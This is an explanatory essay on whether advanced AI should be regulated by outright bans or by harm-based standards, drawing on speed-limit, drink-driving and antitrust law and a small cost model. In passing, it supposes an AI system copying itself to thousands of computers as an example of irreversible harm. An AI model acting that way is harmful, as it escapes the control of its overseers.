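# Outright bans or proof of harm: two ways to write the law for advanced AI

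## What each kind of law requires someone to prove

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would outlaw any AI system that displays any of six listed capabilities, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). A month later, the AI company Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft bill that would let a judge halt a model only on proof of an imminent catastrophe, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

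The two proposals are different kinds of law. A *bright-line prohibition* forbids a described act outright, so proving a violation only requires proving that the defendant did it. A *harm-based standard* applies only if someone proves harm, a stated risk of harm, or a harmful intent. Under this standard, the two sides can agree on everything the defendant did and still spend years disputing what harm it caused or might have caused.

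Advanced AI makes the choice between them difficult. The harms that worry legislators most, such as humans losing control of an AI system altogether, have not happened on the scale they fear, so nobody can prove them by pointing to the damage. A ban avoids that difficulty, but it also forbids some things that may turn out to be harmless.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers also draw an older, similar-sounding distinction between *rules* and *standards*. With a rule, the legislature fixes the content in advance, for example by setting a speed limit of 70 miles an hour. With a standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, the legislature leaves a judge, jury or regulator to settle the content case by case. Both outlaw speeding, but they differ in who decides what counts as speeding and whether they decide before or after the person drives.

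Bans often take the form of rules, and harm tests often take the form of standards, but they need not. Anthropic's draft contains a harm test with figures in it: more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Sanders-Casar bill is a ban on conduct, yet one of its six capabilities is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and Reason points out that people could argue over whether a given speed-up counts as "greatly". So a harm test can be numerical and a conduct ban can be vague. (The word "standard" in "harm-based standard" is looser than the lawyers' sense, since such a law may have a fixed number at its centre.)

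A numerical threshold does not remove all the judgment, either. Fifty deaths can be counted once they have occurred, but when the threshold applies to deaths that might occur, a court has to decide whose forecast to believe and how near a danger must be before it is imminent.

The European Union's AI Act includes a ban that requires proof of actual or likely harm. Article 5 lists prohibited practices, which a 2025 survey in the National Law Review likens to "solid walls". But its prohibition on subliminal and manipulative techniques applies only when they distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. A regulator must therefore prove the distortion and the actual or likely harm, as well as the use of the technique. The facts that someone must prove are a safer guide to what kind of law it is than the law's title.

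### The elements of a case

Lawyers call those facts the *elements* of a case, and the table lists them for four common kinds of law. The *mental element* is the state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, that an offence requires.

| Kind of law | The act | Mental element | Lack of care | Harm | Causation | Can the law act before harm occurs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per se ban | Yes | Usually not, though a criminal penalty may add one | No | No | No | Yes |
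| Strict liability | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Rarely, except by deterrence |
| Negligence | Yes, or a failure to act | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely, except by deterrence |
| Intent offence | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the offence | Only where harm is an element | Often, if the act or an attempt is enough |

Suppose a driver goes 85 miles an hour in a 70 zone and crashes through a farmer's fence. Under a *per se ban*, the purest form of bright-line prohibition, the prosecutor needs only a speed reading, not evidence of the damage. Under *strict liability*, or liability for harm however careful the defendant was, the farmer would have to show that the car broke the fence and what the repair cost. Under *negligence*, or liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, the farmer would also have to show that a reasonable driver would have gone slower or steered better. For an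 *intent offence* such as deliberate damage, the prosecutor must show that the driver meant to hit the fence.

Strict liability requires proof of harm but not of fault, while a per se ban does not require proof of harm. Under strict liability, a company that releases a dangerous AI model without precautions owes nothing if the model happens to cause no harm. Under a per se ban on releasing such models, a company breaks the law by releasing one, even if it would never have hurt anyone. Criminal lawyers also use "strict liability offence" for any crime without a mental element, such as speeding, but here strict liability always means liability for harm.

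A ban can require proof of the defendant's state of mind without requiring proof of harm. The criminal penalties in the Sanders-Casar bill apply to both reckless and intentional violations, as Reason notes, so a prosecutor seeking them would have to prove recklessness or intent, but not harm.

State AI laws already differ in this way. According to the National Law Review, Texas prohibits developing or deploying AI with intent to discriminate against protected classes of people, while Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, requires developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. If a firm's hiring software rejected many qualified women, though nobody at the firm intended it, the firm would have a good defence under the Texas wording. The case under Colorado's wording would depend on what the firm did to test the software.

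Who carries the burden of proof matters as much as what must be proved. In an American criminal trial, the prosecutor must prove each element beyond reasonable doubt; in a civil suit, the claimant usually has to show only that each is more likely than not. Every extra element therefore gives the defendant another way to win. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft would put the burden on the US Commerce Department, which would have to petition a federal court that decides every question "without deference" to the department's view.

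For AI, the four kinds of law differ most in the table's last column. Strict liability and negligence lead to payment after the damage. The prospect of paying may make a company careful beforehand, and a court can sometimes order a person to stop an activity that threatens harm, but the claimant then has to prove the threat. Some intent offences, such as attempted murder, require no victim. A per se ban requires neither a victim nor a threat. However, in 2024 Anthropic complained that "pre-harm enforcement" in a California AI bill was too inflexible for such a young field, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

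### Montana's speed limit

For a few years in the 1990s, Montana had no numerical speed limit for cars on its open highways in daytime. *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, from the radio station KMPT, recounts that the state's "reasonable and prudent" law dated from 1955, gave way to a national limit of 55 miles an hour in 1974, and came back in 1995 after the national limit ended. The statute's wording was "reasonable and proper". Drivers had to consider the traffic, their brakes, the vehicle's weight, the road's slope, width and surface, and the view ahead.

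Around eight o'clock on a Sunday morning in March 1996, a highway patrolman followed Rudy Stanko for about eight miles along State Highway 200 and clocked him at a steady 85 miles per hour. According to the Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the road was dry, the light was good, there was almost no traffic, and Stanko was in a nearly new sports car. But the road was also narrow, hilly and curving, with no shoulders, and frost had buckled it in places. The patrolman considered 85 unreasonable there but gave no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. Two juries in succession found Stanko guilty.

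When the appeal reached the state's supreme court, the judges asked Montana's Attorney General the same question, and the Attorney General could not give a number either. One judge asked how fast someone could drive a new car on a clear day, on a dry road in light traffic, and be sure of obeying the law. The answer was "it depends". About 190 officers patrolled the roads with no specific guidelines on when a speed became illegal, and each used their own judgment.

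The court voted four to three to strike down the speed provision as void for vagueness, a doctrine under which a criminal law is invalid if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. The majority found that the statute did not give drivers fair notice, because it listed factors without indicating how to weigh them, and working out a safe speed from sight lines and stopping distances is a job for highway engineers. It also found that the statute allowed arbitrary enforcement, because the legislature had in effect let individual police officers, judges and juries decide how fast was too fast.

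The dissents have some force. Chief Justice Turnage observed that Montanans had apparently understood the law well enough for forty-three years. Justice Regnier, joined by Justice Gray, argued that driving 85 miles an hour on that road was plainly unreasonable, because a farm vehicle might be just over the next crest. He added that a driver whose own conduct clearly breaks a law cannot attack it for being unclear to others. This is the usual defence of standards, that a law can be unclear in borderline cases and still be clear in others. The majority did not think Stanko's case was clear.

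Montana's law had been a standard that, like negligence in the table, required proof of a lack of care, but it did not require proof of harm or causation. Stanko had hit nothing, and the majority found no evidence that he had endangered anyone. The ruling was narrow. The judges said that the state could still use its separate laws on reckless and careless driving to punish people who lost control of their cars or put others in danger, but it could not punish speed alone without telling drivers what speed was too fast. A week later the Montana Supreme Court (1998) applied the ruling to reverse another speeding conviction, in *State v. Leuchtman*.

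The legislature adopted numerical limits the following year. A later version of the statute, the Montana Legislature's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions, MCA*, sets 70 miles an hour by day and 65 by night on ordinary highways, and allows a driver 10 more to overtake on a two-lane road. It also keeps the old duty to drive no faster than is "reasonable and prudent" for the conditions, even within those limits. Drivers therefore have notice of the maximum speed but must still go slower when conditions such as ice require it.

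Courts sometimes uphold criminal laws that contain vague words. *Vagueness in Colorado Driving Laws*, an article from 1978, describes an American antitrust statute that forbade selling goods at "unreasonably low prices" to destroy competition. The statute survived a vagueness challenge, partly because earlier law had already condemned selling below cost without a business reason, and partly because the prosecutor had to prove predatory intent. Someone who is trying to ruin a competitor has less reason to complain that the law surprised them. But the intent requirement means the prosecutor has to prove the seller's purpose as well as the low price.

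### Speed, overbreadth and evasion

Three criteria are useful for comparing these laws when they apply to AI. They overlap with advice from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, which told California that a good definition of the models a law covers tracks risk, resists circumvention, and is clear and flexible.

*Speed* means how soon a law can stop a danger. The delay includes the time that proof takes and, if harm is an element, the wait for the harm to occur. Stanko's ticket took two jury trials, an appeal and two years and nine months to resolve, even though the facts were hardly in dispute. Bans can also be slow, since someone has to discover the forbidden act and whoever committed it may challenge the ban in court. Harm-based standards need not be slow. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) suggests that for imminent catastrophic risks a government agency might impose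 a provisional order, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

*Overbreadth* is the degree to which a rule forbids harmless or useful acts along with harmful ones, and *underinclusion* is the degree to which it misses acts as harmful as those it covers. A speed limit of 70 is overbroad at noon on a straight, empty road and underinclusive in a blizzard, and changing the number reduces one problem but worsens the other. The same is true of a *compute threshold*, a legal trigger set at a given number of computing operations used to train a model. Anthropic proposes to cover large developers whose models take more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, but concedes that the computing needed for a dangerous model may fall over time. If it does, the threshold will miss some of the models it was meant to cover. Standards avoid this problem, but they can be overbroad in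 practice if they are vague enough, because a cautious driver who does not know the limit may drive at 50 where 75 would be safe.

*Ease of evasion* is how little effort it takes for someone to change their conduct so that it falls outside the law but remains dangerous. It differs from underinclusion, which exists even if nobody is trying to escape the law. A developer who trains a model with slightly fewer operations than the threshold, purely to avoid the law, is evading it. Harm-based standards encourage defendants to limit the evidence against them instead of changing their conduct. For example, if liability depends on what a company knew, a company that never tests its model for dangerous abilities leaves very little evidence that it knew about them.

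## When a fixed ban costs less than judging case by case

Montana's old speed law left every driver, patrolman and judge to work out how fast was too fast. With a limit of 70, the legislature decides this once for everybody. Economists who study law treat the choice between these two kinds of law as a matter of cost. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, Ehrlich and Posner (1974) argued that how precise a law should be depends on what the precision costs and what it saves. A precise law is easier to obey and cheaper to enforce, but it takes more work to draft and fits some cases badly.

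### Writing the law and applying it

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) analyzed how the cost of a law depends on when its content is decided. Rules cost more to write, because someone has to research the right answer in advance. Standards cost more to apply, because everyone who wants to obey has to guess what a court would decide, and the court has to settle any dispute.

Lawmakers write a law once, but people may apply it millions of times, so whether a rule or a standard costs less depends on how often the conduct occurs. Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and $1,000 to apply to each case, and a standard costs $100,000 to write and $10,000 to apply. The rule costs $900,000 more at the start but saves $9,000 a case, so it becomes cheaper after 100 cases. The cases also have to be alike, because if each of the 100 needs a different answer, the drafters must either write 100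 clauses or ignore the differences.

Kaplow added that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard because they can more easily find out what it requires. He also distinguished when a law's content is decided from how complex it is. Critics often blame rules in general for being overbroad when the problem is that a particular rule is too simple. A speed limit that changed with the weather, shown on electronic signs, would still be a rule, but it would suit blizzards and clear days better than a fixed limit of 70.

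By this reasoning, a detailed rule is poorly suited to the most advanced AI, because only a few companies train the most capable models and each generation differs from the last. A rule would save little work on repeated cases, so the argument for a ban has to rest mainly on the consequences of getting individual cases wrong.

### The cost of mistakes

In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), Frank Easterbrook, a Chicago law professor who later became a federal judge, argued that a legal system should minimise the total of three costs: harmful practices that escape, useful practices that the law condemns or deters, and the expense of running the system. The third cost alone can decide whether a full inquiry is worthwhile. As Easterbrook wrote, "We do not hold three-week trials about parking tickets." Courts now use his reasoning in antitrust cases to help choose between outright condemnation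 and a full inquiry.

Easterbrook argued that a ban makes sense when a type of conduct is so rarely useful that losing the useful instances costs less than examining each one. If nearly all instances are useful, the same logic favours allowing them all. His example was tying, in which a seller supplies one product only to customers who also take another. Suppose 5% of tying arrangements are harmful and courts decide 10% of cases wrongly. Out of 1,000 arrangements, the courts would condemn 45 of the 50 harmful ones but also 95 of the 950 useful ones, so more than two-thirds of the condemnations would be mistakes. Easterbrook suspected that the true error rate might be higher than 10%, since federal appeals courts reversed 17.3% of civil antitrust cases in 1983.

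He also had little faith in open-ended inquiry. He thought twelve economists with all the available data and an unlimited computing budget would not agree on whether a given business practice helped consumers. A court that considers every fact about an industry encourages lawyers to keep looking for more, because any fact might decide the case.

Since mistakes are inevitable, Easterbrook preferred courts to err towards permission. If a court wrongly tolerates a monopoly, the monopoly's high prices eventually attract competitors, but a useful practice tends to stay banned once a court has wrongly condemned it. Later courts follow the precedent, and defendants usually deny the practice instead of explaining why it was useful, so judges seldom hear the evidence that might change their minds.

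Baker (2015) replied in *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis* that antitrust conservatives who reason this way systematically overstate wrongful condemnations and understate wrongful acquittals. Even if Easterbrook was right about monopolies, his preference for permitting conduct depends on the harm fading with time. Competitors can undercut an overpriced product, but no market process can bring back people who have died or recall an AI system that has copied itself to thousands of computers.

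### An illustrative model

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how these costs interact. Suppose many people want to do something that is usually harmless but sometimes harmful. The law can allow every act, ban every act, or have a court or regulator judge each one.

| Symbol | Meaning | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* | Share of acts that are harmful | 0.3 | 0.1 |
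| *H* | Harm from each harmful act | 100 | 100 |
| *B* | Benefit of each harmless act | 10 | 50 |
| *c* | Cost of one inquiry | 5 | 1 |
| *m* | Share of harmful acts that the inquiry misses | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *f* | Share of harmless acts that the inquiry wrongly condemns | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *d* | Share of the harm that lands before a ruling | 0.5 | 0 |

The expected cost per act is then:

- *qH* if the law allows every act
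- (1 − *q*)*B* if it bans every act
- *c* + *qH* × (*m* + (1 − *m*)*d*) + (1 − *q*)*fB* if someone judges each act

The last formula has three parts. Each inquiry costs *c*. A harmful act does all its damage if the inquiry misses it, and the fraction *d* of its damage if the inquiry catches it. The inquiry also stops some harmless acts, and their benefits are lost.

In the first example, 30 of every 100 acts are harmful and 70 are harmless. Allowing them all causes 3,000 in harm, while banning them all loses 700 in benefits. Judging each act leads to losses of 500 for the inquiries, 600 from the six harmful acts wrongly allowed, 1,200 from the damage the other 24 do before they are stopped, and 70 from seven harmless acts wrongly condemned. These total 2,370, or 23.7 per act, so the ban causes the smallest loss by far.

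In the second example, harmful acts are rarer, harmless ones are worth five times as much, and rulings are instant and cost little. Judging each act now costs the least, at 7.5 per act. The table below adds two variations, one with slower rulings and one with both slower rulings and ten times the harm.

| Cost per act | Allow all | Ban all | Judge each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 30 | **7** | 23.7 |
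| Second example | 10 | 45 | **7.5** |
| Second example, half the harm lands before a ruling | **10** | 45 | 11.5 |
| The same, with *H* raised to 1,000 | 100 | **45** | 65.5 |

Delayed rulings can favor permission rather than a ban. When half the harm in the second example occurs before a ruling, permission costs the least, because the harmless acts are so valuable. It becomes less costly than judging case by case once about 31% of the harm occurs early. The ban costs the least only when each harmful act does ten times the damage, and even then judging would have the lowest cost, at 25.5, if rulings were instant. In the first example, the ban costs the least even with instant rulings, because the harmless acts are worth too little to justify the cost of sorting them from the harmful ones.

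Only harm that a ruling comes too late to undo counts towards *d*. Little of the loss from an overcharge is permanent if a court can order the company to refund it, but a death is permanent as soon as it happens. When all the harm is irreversible and happens before the ruling, *d* is 1, and judging each act is always worse than allowing them all, because it adds inquiries and wrongful condemnations without preventing any harm. The choice is then between a ban and permission, and a ban is better if the expected harm, *qH*, exceeds the benefits it would sacrifice, (1 − *q*)*B*.

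That conclusion leaves out deterrence, because in the model, people act the same way whether or not they expect a court to judge them. With deterrence, negligence and strict liability can reduce harm even when every ruling comes too late. Deterrence can also add to the drawbacks of judging case by case, if people give up harmless acts for fear that a court will get their case wrong.

The model also makes bans look better than they would be in practice, because it assumes that everyone obeys them and that enforcement costs nothing. Kaplow (1997) noted in *General Characteristics of Rules* that people devise schemes to get around simple commands. If all the harmless users obeyed the ban in the first example, it would still cost less than judging case by case as long as fewer than about 56% of the harmful acts continued. Where the two costs are closer, a little evasion would make judging the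 cheaper option.

The most serious omission for AI is that legislators may not know *q*, the share of acts that are harmful. With the other numbers in the first example unchanged, a ban costs least if *q* is above about 9%, and permission costs least if it is below that. A legislature that believed *q* was 30% when it was 5% would ban something it should have allowed. Experience could correct the estimate, but a ban that people obey prevents that experience. Judging case by case produces evidence about which acts are harmful, though some of that evidence comes from acts that cause damage.

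### Drink-driving limits

Drink-driving law changed as the theory describes, from case-by-case judgment to a numerical limit. Under the older offences, an arrest depended largely on a police officer's impression of the driver, and the trial then relied on vague definitions, according to a chapter of *Traffic Safety* (2004) on the website Science Serving Society. *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving*, a European review from 2020, adds that the offence of being "drunk in charge" of a vehicle missed much of the problem, because many drivers impaired by alcohol are far from drunk.

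Norway passed the first law with a fixed limit in 1936, at a blood-alcohol concentration of 0.05 grams per decilitre. In 1939 Indiana took the more cautious step of adopting a presumptive limit, at 0.15, and was the first US state to do so, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. A reading above a presumptive limit counts as evidence that the driver was impaired. Later "per se" laws made the reading itself the offence. *Preventing Impaired Driving*, a 1999 review, explains that a prosecutor under such a law needs no evidence of impairment beyond a reading of 0.08 or higher, which makes convictions easier to obtain.

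Drink-driving suits a fixed rule for several of the reasons in the model. The offence is common and repetitive, and American police arrested more than 1.4 million drivers a year for it in the late 2000s. A breath test is cheaper than an argument about how steadily someone was walking. Obeying the law usually costs a driver little more than a taxi fare, and a trial can judge the driving only after any crash has happened.

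However, most drunken journeys end safely, so drink-driving would fail a test that required nearly every instance to do harm. The ban is justified because the harm is so much larger than the benefit. If one drunken journey in 10,000 caused $10 million of harm (again, invented figures), a ban would be cheaper than permission as long as the average harmless journey was worth less than about $1,000. The same reasoning could support a ban on an AI practice that is almost always harmless, if the rare disaster is large enough and the practice is not worth much.

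The number is also related to the danger. *Alcohol and Transportation Safety* (2001), from the US government's alcohol research institute (NIAAA), describes a review of 112 studies which concluded that even modest amounts of alcohol impair some driving skills. But the research does not show an obvious place to set the limit. *Impact of a New Law to Reduce the Legal Blood Alcohol Concentration* reports that crash risk begins to rise at 0.04 to 0.05, so a limit of 0.08 permits some dangerous driving. It gives limits of 0.02 in Sweden and 0.03 in Japan. The National Academies' *Getting to Zero Alcohol-Impaired Driving Fatalities* (2018) recommended that American states lower the limit to 0.05, citing an estimate that this would save more than 1,500 lives a year.

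The best-known evidence on whether the limits save lives comes from *Reviews of Evidence Regarding Interventions to Reduce Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (Shults, Elder and colleagues, 2001). The reviewers found nine studies of American states that had lowered the limit from 0.10 to 0.08, all of which used police reports of crashes. Seven of the studies had a comparison group, such as a neighbouring state that had not changed its law, and for these the reviewers subtracted the percentage change in the comparison group from the percentage change in the state with the new law. The median result was a 7% fall in alcohol-related deaths, and the middle half of the results ranged from a 4% to a 15% fall.

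In contrast to the other results, alcohol-related deaths in Vermont rose 45% relative to New Hampshire. But each state had fewer than 100 such deaths over the three years of the study, and the confidence interval ran from a 13% fall to a 144% rise. The estimate is too imprecise to be more than weak evidence against the other results.

A bigger difficulty is that several states began to confiscate the licences of drivers who failed or refused a breath test at about the time they lowered the limit. In California, fatal alcohol-related crashes fell 12% after the 0.08 law, but *Preventing Impaired Driving* notes that the state introduced licence confiscation six months later, and that one study found that most of the effect came after that. Shults and colleagues cite two attempts to separate the effects of the two policies. One found a 5% fall in alcohol-related fatal crashes in four states that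 had confiscated licences for years before they lowered the limit. The other used a statistical model and estimated that the 0.08 laws led to an 8% fall in deaths among drivers who had been drinking. Both estimates are close to the overall median, which suggests that the lower limit had some effect of its own.

The measurements were rough because police did not test every driver. Many of the studies instead counted types of crash in which drinking is common, such as fatal single-vehicle crashes at night, about 64% of which involved alcohol in 1999. Because the other 36% did not, this method tends to make a law look less effective than it is.

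Later reviews are less encouraging. *Do alcohol control policies work?*, a 2019 review of reviews, found three on blood-alcohol limits, judged all three to be at high risk of bias, and rated the effect of limits on their own as "uncertain". One of the three had found no benefit unless the limit came with other measures. *Evidence From the Decade of Action for Road Safety*, a 2022 review of low- and middle-income countries, found benefits in four of seven studies of lower limits. It cites one study from Brazil that reported a 16% fall in deaths in São Paulo two years after a stricter 2008 law, and another that found no significant change after five years. A legal limit probably does little if drivers do not expect to be tested.

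These studies also measure the effect of lowering the limit from 0.10 to 0.08. They provide much less evidence about the effect of first replacing a police officer's judgment with a fixed limit. That replacement was only partial, since states usually kept the older offence of driving while intoxicated when they added per se laws. The early Scandinavian laws are a closer test of that change, and researchers generally regard them as a success, but the *Traffic Safety* chapter notes that one scholar, Ross, examined the evidence and did not find it convincing.

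## How antitrust law condemns some agreements without proof of harm

American judges wrote the best-known bans in antitrust law, unlike the drink-driving limits, which came from legislatures. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids "every" contract or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Taken literally, that would outlaw ordinary business. Even a farmer's agreement to sell a cow restrains trade, because he can no longer sell it to another buyer. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Act forbids only unreasonable restraints, which left judges to decide what was unreasonable.

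Courts judge agreements in two main ways. Under *per se illegality*, they condemn some agreements without examining their effects. Under the *rule of reason*, they weigh an agreement's actual harms and benefits to competition. The same statutory sentence is therefore a bright-line prohibition for some agreements and a harm-based standard for the rest.

### A price-fixing case

During a gasoline glut in the 1930s, the major American oil companies agreed to buy and store the surplus to keep prices up. A jury convicted many of them, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co., Inc.* (1940).

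In a case like this, the prosecutor has to prove that competitors agreed to influence prices. The oil companies had not agreed on a particular price, but agreeing to buy up the surplus was enough. The prosecutor does not have to prove that prices rose, or that the defendants controlled enough of the market to raise them. A private claimant who wants compensation must also prove a financial loss, but an agreement can be illegal without that proof. Much of the argument is therefore about whether the competitors agreed at all, which is harder to settle when they merely use the same pricing software.

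The oil companies' main excuse was that competition had become ruinous. The Court refused to consider it, and held that good intentions and the special problems of the oil industry were no defence either. Earlier rulings had barred defendants from arguing that the price they fixed was reasonable or that it benefited consumers.

The Court had explained the reason in 1927, in a case about makers of bathroom pottery. A fixed price that is reasonable today may become unreasonable when conditions change, and if the competitors have stopped competing, nothing will bring it down. If competitors could legally fix reasonable prices, the government would have to keep checking those prices for as long as the agreement lasted.

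### How a practice earns a ban

Judges are supposed to ban a type of agreement only after they have seen many examples of it. Once they can confidently predict that the rule of reason would condemn it, they presume it is unreasonable and do not let the defendant prove otherwise. *Disapproval of Quick Look Approval* (2022) quotes the usual description of such agreements as having a "pernicious effect on competition" and lacking "any redeeming virtue".

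That description comes from a 1958 case about the Northern Pacific railway. Congress had granted the railway's predecessor large areas of land, and the railway sold or leased much of it on condition that the occupants ship their goods on its trains. The U.S. Supreme Court condemned the arrangement without a trial, and listed price fixing, division of markets, group boycotts and tying as practices that courts had found unlawful in themselves. Tying is a partial exception because the plaintiff must present some evidence about the market, though not proof of harm. According to *Regulation of Business*, a note on the case, the plaintiff must show that the seller has enough economic power over the first product to restrain competition in the second.

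*Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), a U.S. Supreme Court case, was the hardest test of courts' need for experience. About 1,750 doctors, some 70% of those in the county, belonged to a foundation that set the maximum fees they could charge patients on approved insurance plans. The doctors argued that the limits had saved patients and insurers millions of dollars. Arizona argued that the doctors kept voting to raise the limits, which pushed fees up.

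Three appeals judges had disagreed. One thought the courts knew too little about health care to condemn the practice outright. Another, Anthony Kennedy, wanted to see the evidence from a trial first. The third would have applied the ban, and the Supreme Court agreed with him by four votes to three. For its ruling, the Court assumed that the doctors were right about every disputed fact, and still found that they had broken the law.

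The majority rejected all the doctors' defences. Fixing maximum rather than minimum prices was no excuse, because a maximum can disguise a uniform price, and between 85% and 95% of the county's doctors were billing at or above it. Nor did it matter that they were professionals, or that judges had little experience of health care, since judges had plenty of experience of price fixing. In a footnote, the majority distinguished a familiar practice in an unfamiliar industry from a new practice, which courts should not ban until they have considerable experience of judging it under the rule of reason.

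The Court admitted that this approach condemns some agreements that a full inquiry would have found reasonable, but it accepted this in exchange for certainty for businesses and shorter litigation. Even so, Arizona filed its complaint in October 1978 and did not get its ruling until June 1982, and most of that time went to deciding whether the ban applied.

### A case under the rule of reason

Courts examine most other agreements more fully. Most federal appeals courts now divide the inquiry into steps, and the burden of proof shifts between the two sides (Carrier and Lemley, 2025, *Rule or Reason?*). Carrier (2009), in *The Rule of Reason*, describes a case that went through all four steps, in which a California hospital had set training requirements for performing caesarean sections that excluded family doctors.

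1. The plaintiff must prove a substantial harm to competition. The court found one, because the hospital had 100% of the local market.
2. The defendant must then offer a benefit to competition. The hospital said that minimum training protected patients, and the court accepted that this improved the quality of its service.
3. The plaintiff can answer that the defendant could get the same benefit in a way that restricts competition less. The suggested alternatives would have required the hospital to collect more information from doctors at substantial cost, so the plaintiff failed here.
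4. The court weighs the harm against the benefit. It found that the benefit to patients offset any harm, and the hospital won.

When courts weigh an agreement's benefits, they count only benefits to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider a professional society's argument that competitive bidding among engineers would lead to unsafe buildings. Carrier and Lemley note that a government, but not private companies, may decide that some other value matters more than competition.

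The fourth step is in doubt. The Supreme Court listed only the first three in its two most recent descriptions of the test, in 2018 and 2021. That leaves it unclear how courts should treat an agreement that has both real harms and benefits that nothing else could achieve. Carrier and Lemley want courts to keep the fourth step, and think judges avoid it because weighing economic evidence is hard.

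### How often plaintiffs win

Judges rarely get as far as weighing harms against benefits. *The Real Rule of Reason* (Carrier 1999) examined 495 final judgments in rule-of-reason cases from 1977 to 1999. In 84% of them the plaintiff failed to prove a significant harm to competition, and in only 4% did the court weigh harms against benefits. The 2009 survey found 222 final judgments over the next ten years. The plaintiff failed to prove significant harm in 215 of them (97%), and the court weighed harms against benefits in five. Defendants won every case except the one the US government brought against Visa and MasterCard, which had barred their member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards.

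An update to February 2021 added 180 cases, and the court weighed harms against benefits in only one of them. That brings the total to 26 of 897 cases since 1977, or about 3%. Carrier and Lemley write that plaintiffs fail at the first step in 97% of modern cases, but that figure fits only the cases since 1999. For the whole period, they cite a count of 809 out of 897, or 90%.

These figures make plaintiffs' chances under the rule of reason look worse than they are, because they leave out most of the ways plaintiffs succeed. Davis and Lande (2013), in *Toward an Empirical and Theoretical Assessment of Private Antitrust Enforcement*, point out that the 2009 survey counted only final judgments. A dismissal is a final judgment for the defendant, but when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, it continues and usually settles. If judges dismissed 60 out of 100 cases and the defendants in the other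 40 paid to settle, a survey of final judgments would record 60 wins for defendants and none for plaintiffs, although 40 plaintiffs got money.

Davis and Lande studied 60 large private antitrust cases, nearly all of which ended in settlements. Plaintiffs recovered more than $30 billion in total, with over $17 billion from rule-of-reason cases and about $10 billion from purely per se ones. This sample has the opposite bias, because Davis and Lande chose cases in which plaintiffs had recovered a lot of money. A single case against Visa and MasterCard accounts for almost $7 billion of the rule-of-reason total, and without it the two totals are roughly equal. The study shows that plaintiffs can win large sums under the rule of reason, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

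Klerman and Lee conclude in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, a review of forty years of research, that the cases that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes, though win rates can still reveal something about the law. Carrier's surveys are good evidence that losing plaintiffs lose at proof of harm, but poor evidence about a plaintiff's overall chances. They also miss people who never sued because they expected to fail to prove harm, and counting those people would make the rule of reason look worse for plaintiffs.

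### Lifting bans that went too far

The Supreme Court has abandoned several of its per se bans. The three below all concerned agreements between a supplier and its dealers, rather than between competitors.

| What the supplier did | Ban imposed | Ban lifted | Years in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited where or to whom dealers could resell | *Schwinn*, 1967 | *Sylvania*, 1977 | 10 |
| Set a maximum resale price | *Albrecht*, 1968 | *Khan*, 1997 | 29 |
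| Set a minimum resale price | *Dr. Miles*, 1911 | *Leegin*, 2007 | 96 |

Economists had come to think that such agreements could help customers. A shop that gives good advice about bicycles may stop giving it if customers listen and then buy from a discounter. A minimum price or an exclusive territory protects the shop from that. A maximum price can stop a dealer with no local competitors from overcharging. The Court moved these agreements to the rule of reason, under which they can still be illegal.

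The Court imposed at least two of the three bans without the experience that is supposed to justify one. In 1963 it declined to ban territorial limits on dealers because it knew too little about them, but it banned them just four years later. Its ban on minimum resale prices rested on an old common-law rule against restricting what buyers do with their property, not on the practice's economic effects, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Leegin v. PSKS* (2007).

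That ban also kept courts from hearing evidence against it. Leegin, a maker of leather goods, had stopped supplying a shop that sold its products at a discount. The trial judge excluded Leegin's expert testimony about the benefits of its pricing policy because benefits were irrelevant under a per se ban (*Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc. v. PSKS, Inc.*, U.S. Supreme Court, 2007). Easterbrook had warned of this problem when he argued that mistaken bans tend to last.

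Not everyone agrees that the bans were mistakes. The Court decided *Leegin* five to four, and Anthony Kennedy, who had wanted a trial in *Maricopa*, wrote the majority opinion. Justice Breyer's dissent objected that separating good agreements from bad ones case by case is expensive and difficult, according to Filewrapper's *vertical retail price maintenance no longer per se violation of antitrust law* (2007). Carrier and Lemley accept that antitrust law overreached in the 1950s and 1960s, but they also attribute the retreat to an ideological belief that most antitrust enforcement was unnecessary.

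### Escaping a ban by redescribing the conduct

Courts can also keep a ban in place but decide that it doesn't cover the conduct before them. Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI) represents the owners of musical copyrights. It sold broadcasters a blanket licence, which *Antitrust in Health Care* (1981) describes as permission to perform any of the works in its collection for a flat fee or a percentage of revenue. The television network CBS sued, arguing that composers who would otherwise compete were selling their music together at a single price.

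That was literally price fixing, but in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to apply the ban. It reasoned that a licence giving immediate access to a vast collection of songs was a different product from permission to use one song, and that no composer could sell such a licence alone. The Court sent the case back to be judged under the rule of reason, and BMI won.

Three years later, the doctors in *Maricopa* tried the same argument, saying that their fee limits made a new kind of insurance possible. The majority replied that insurers could set the limits themselves, so the insurance did not require the doctors to agree on prices.

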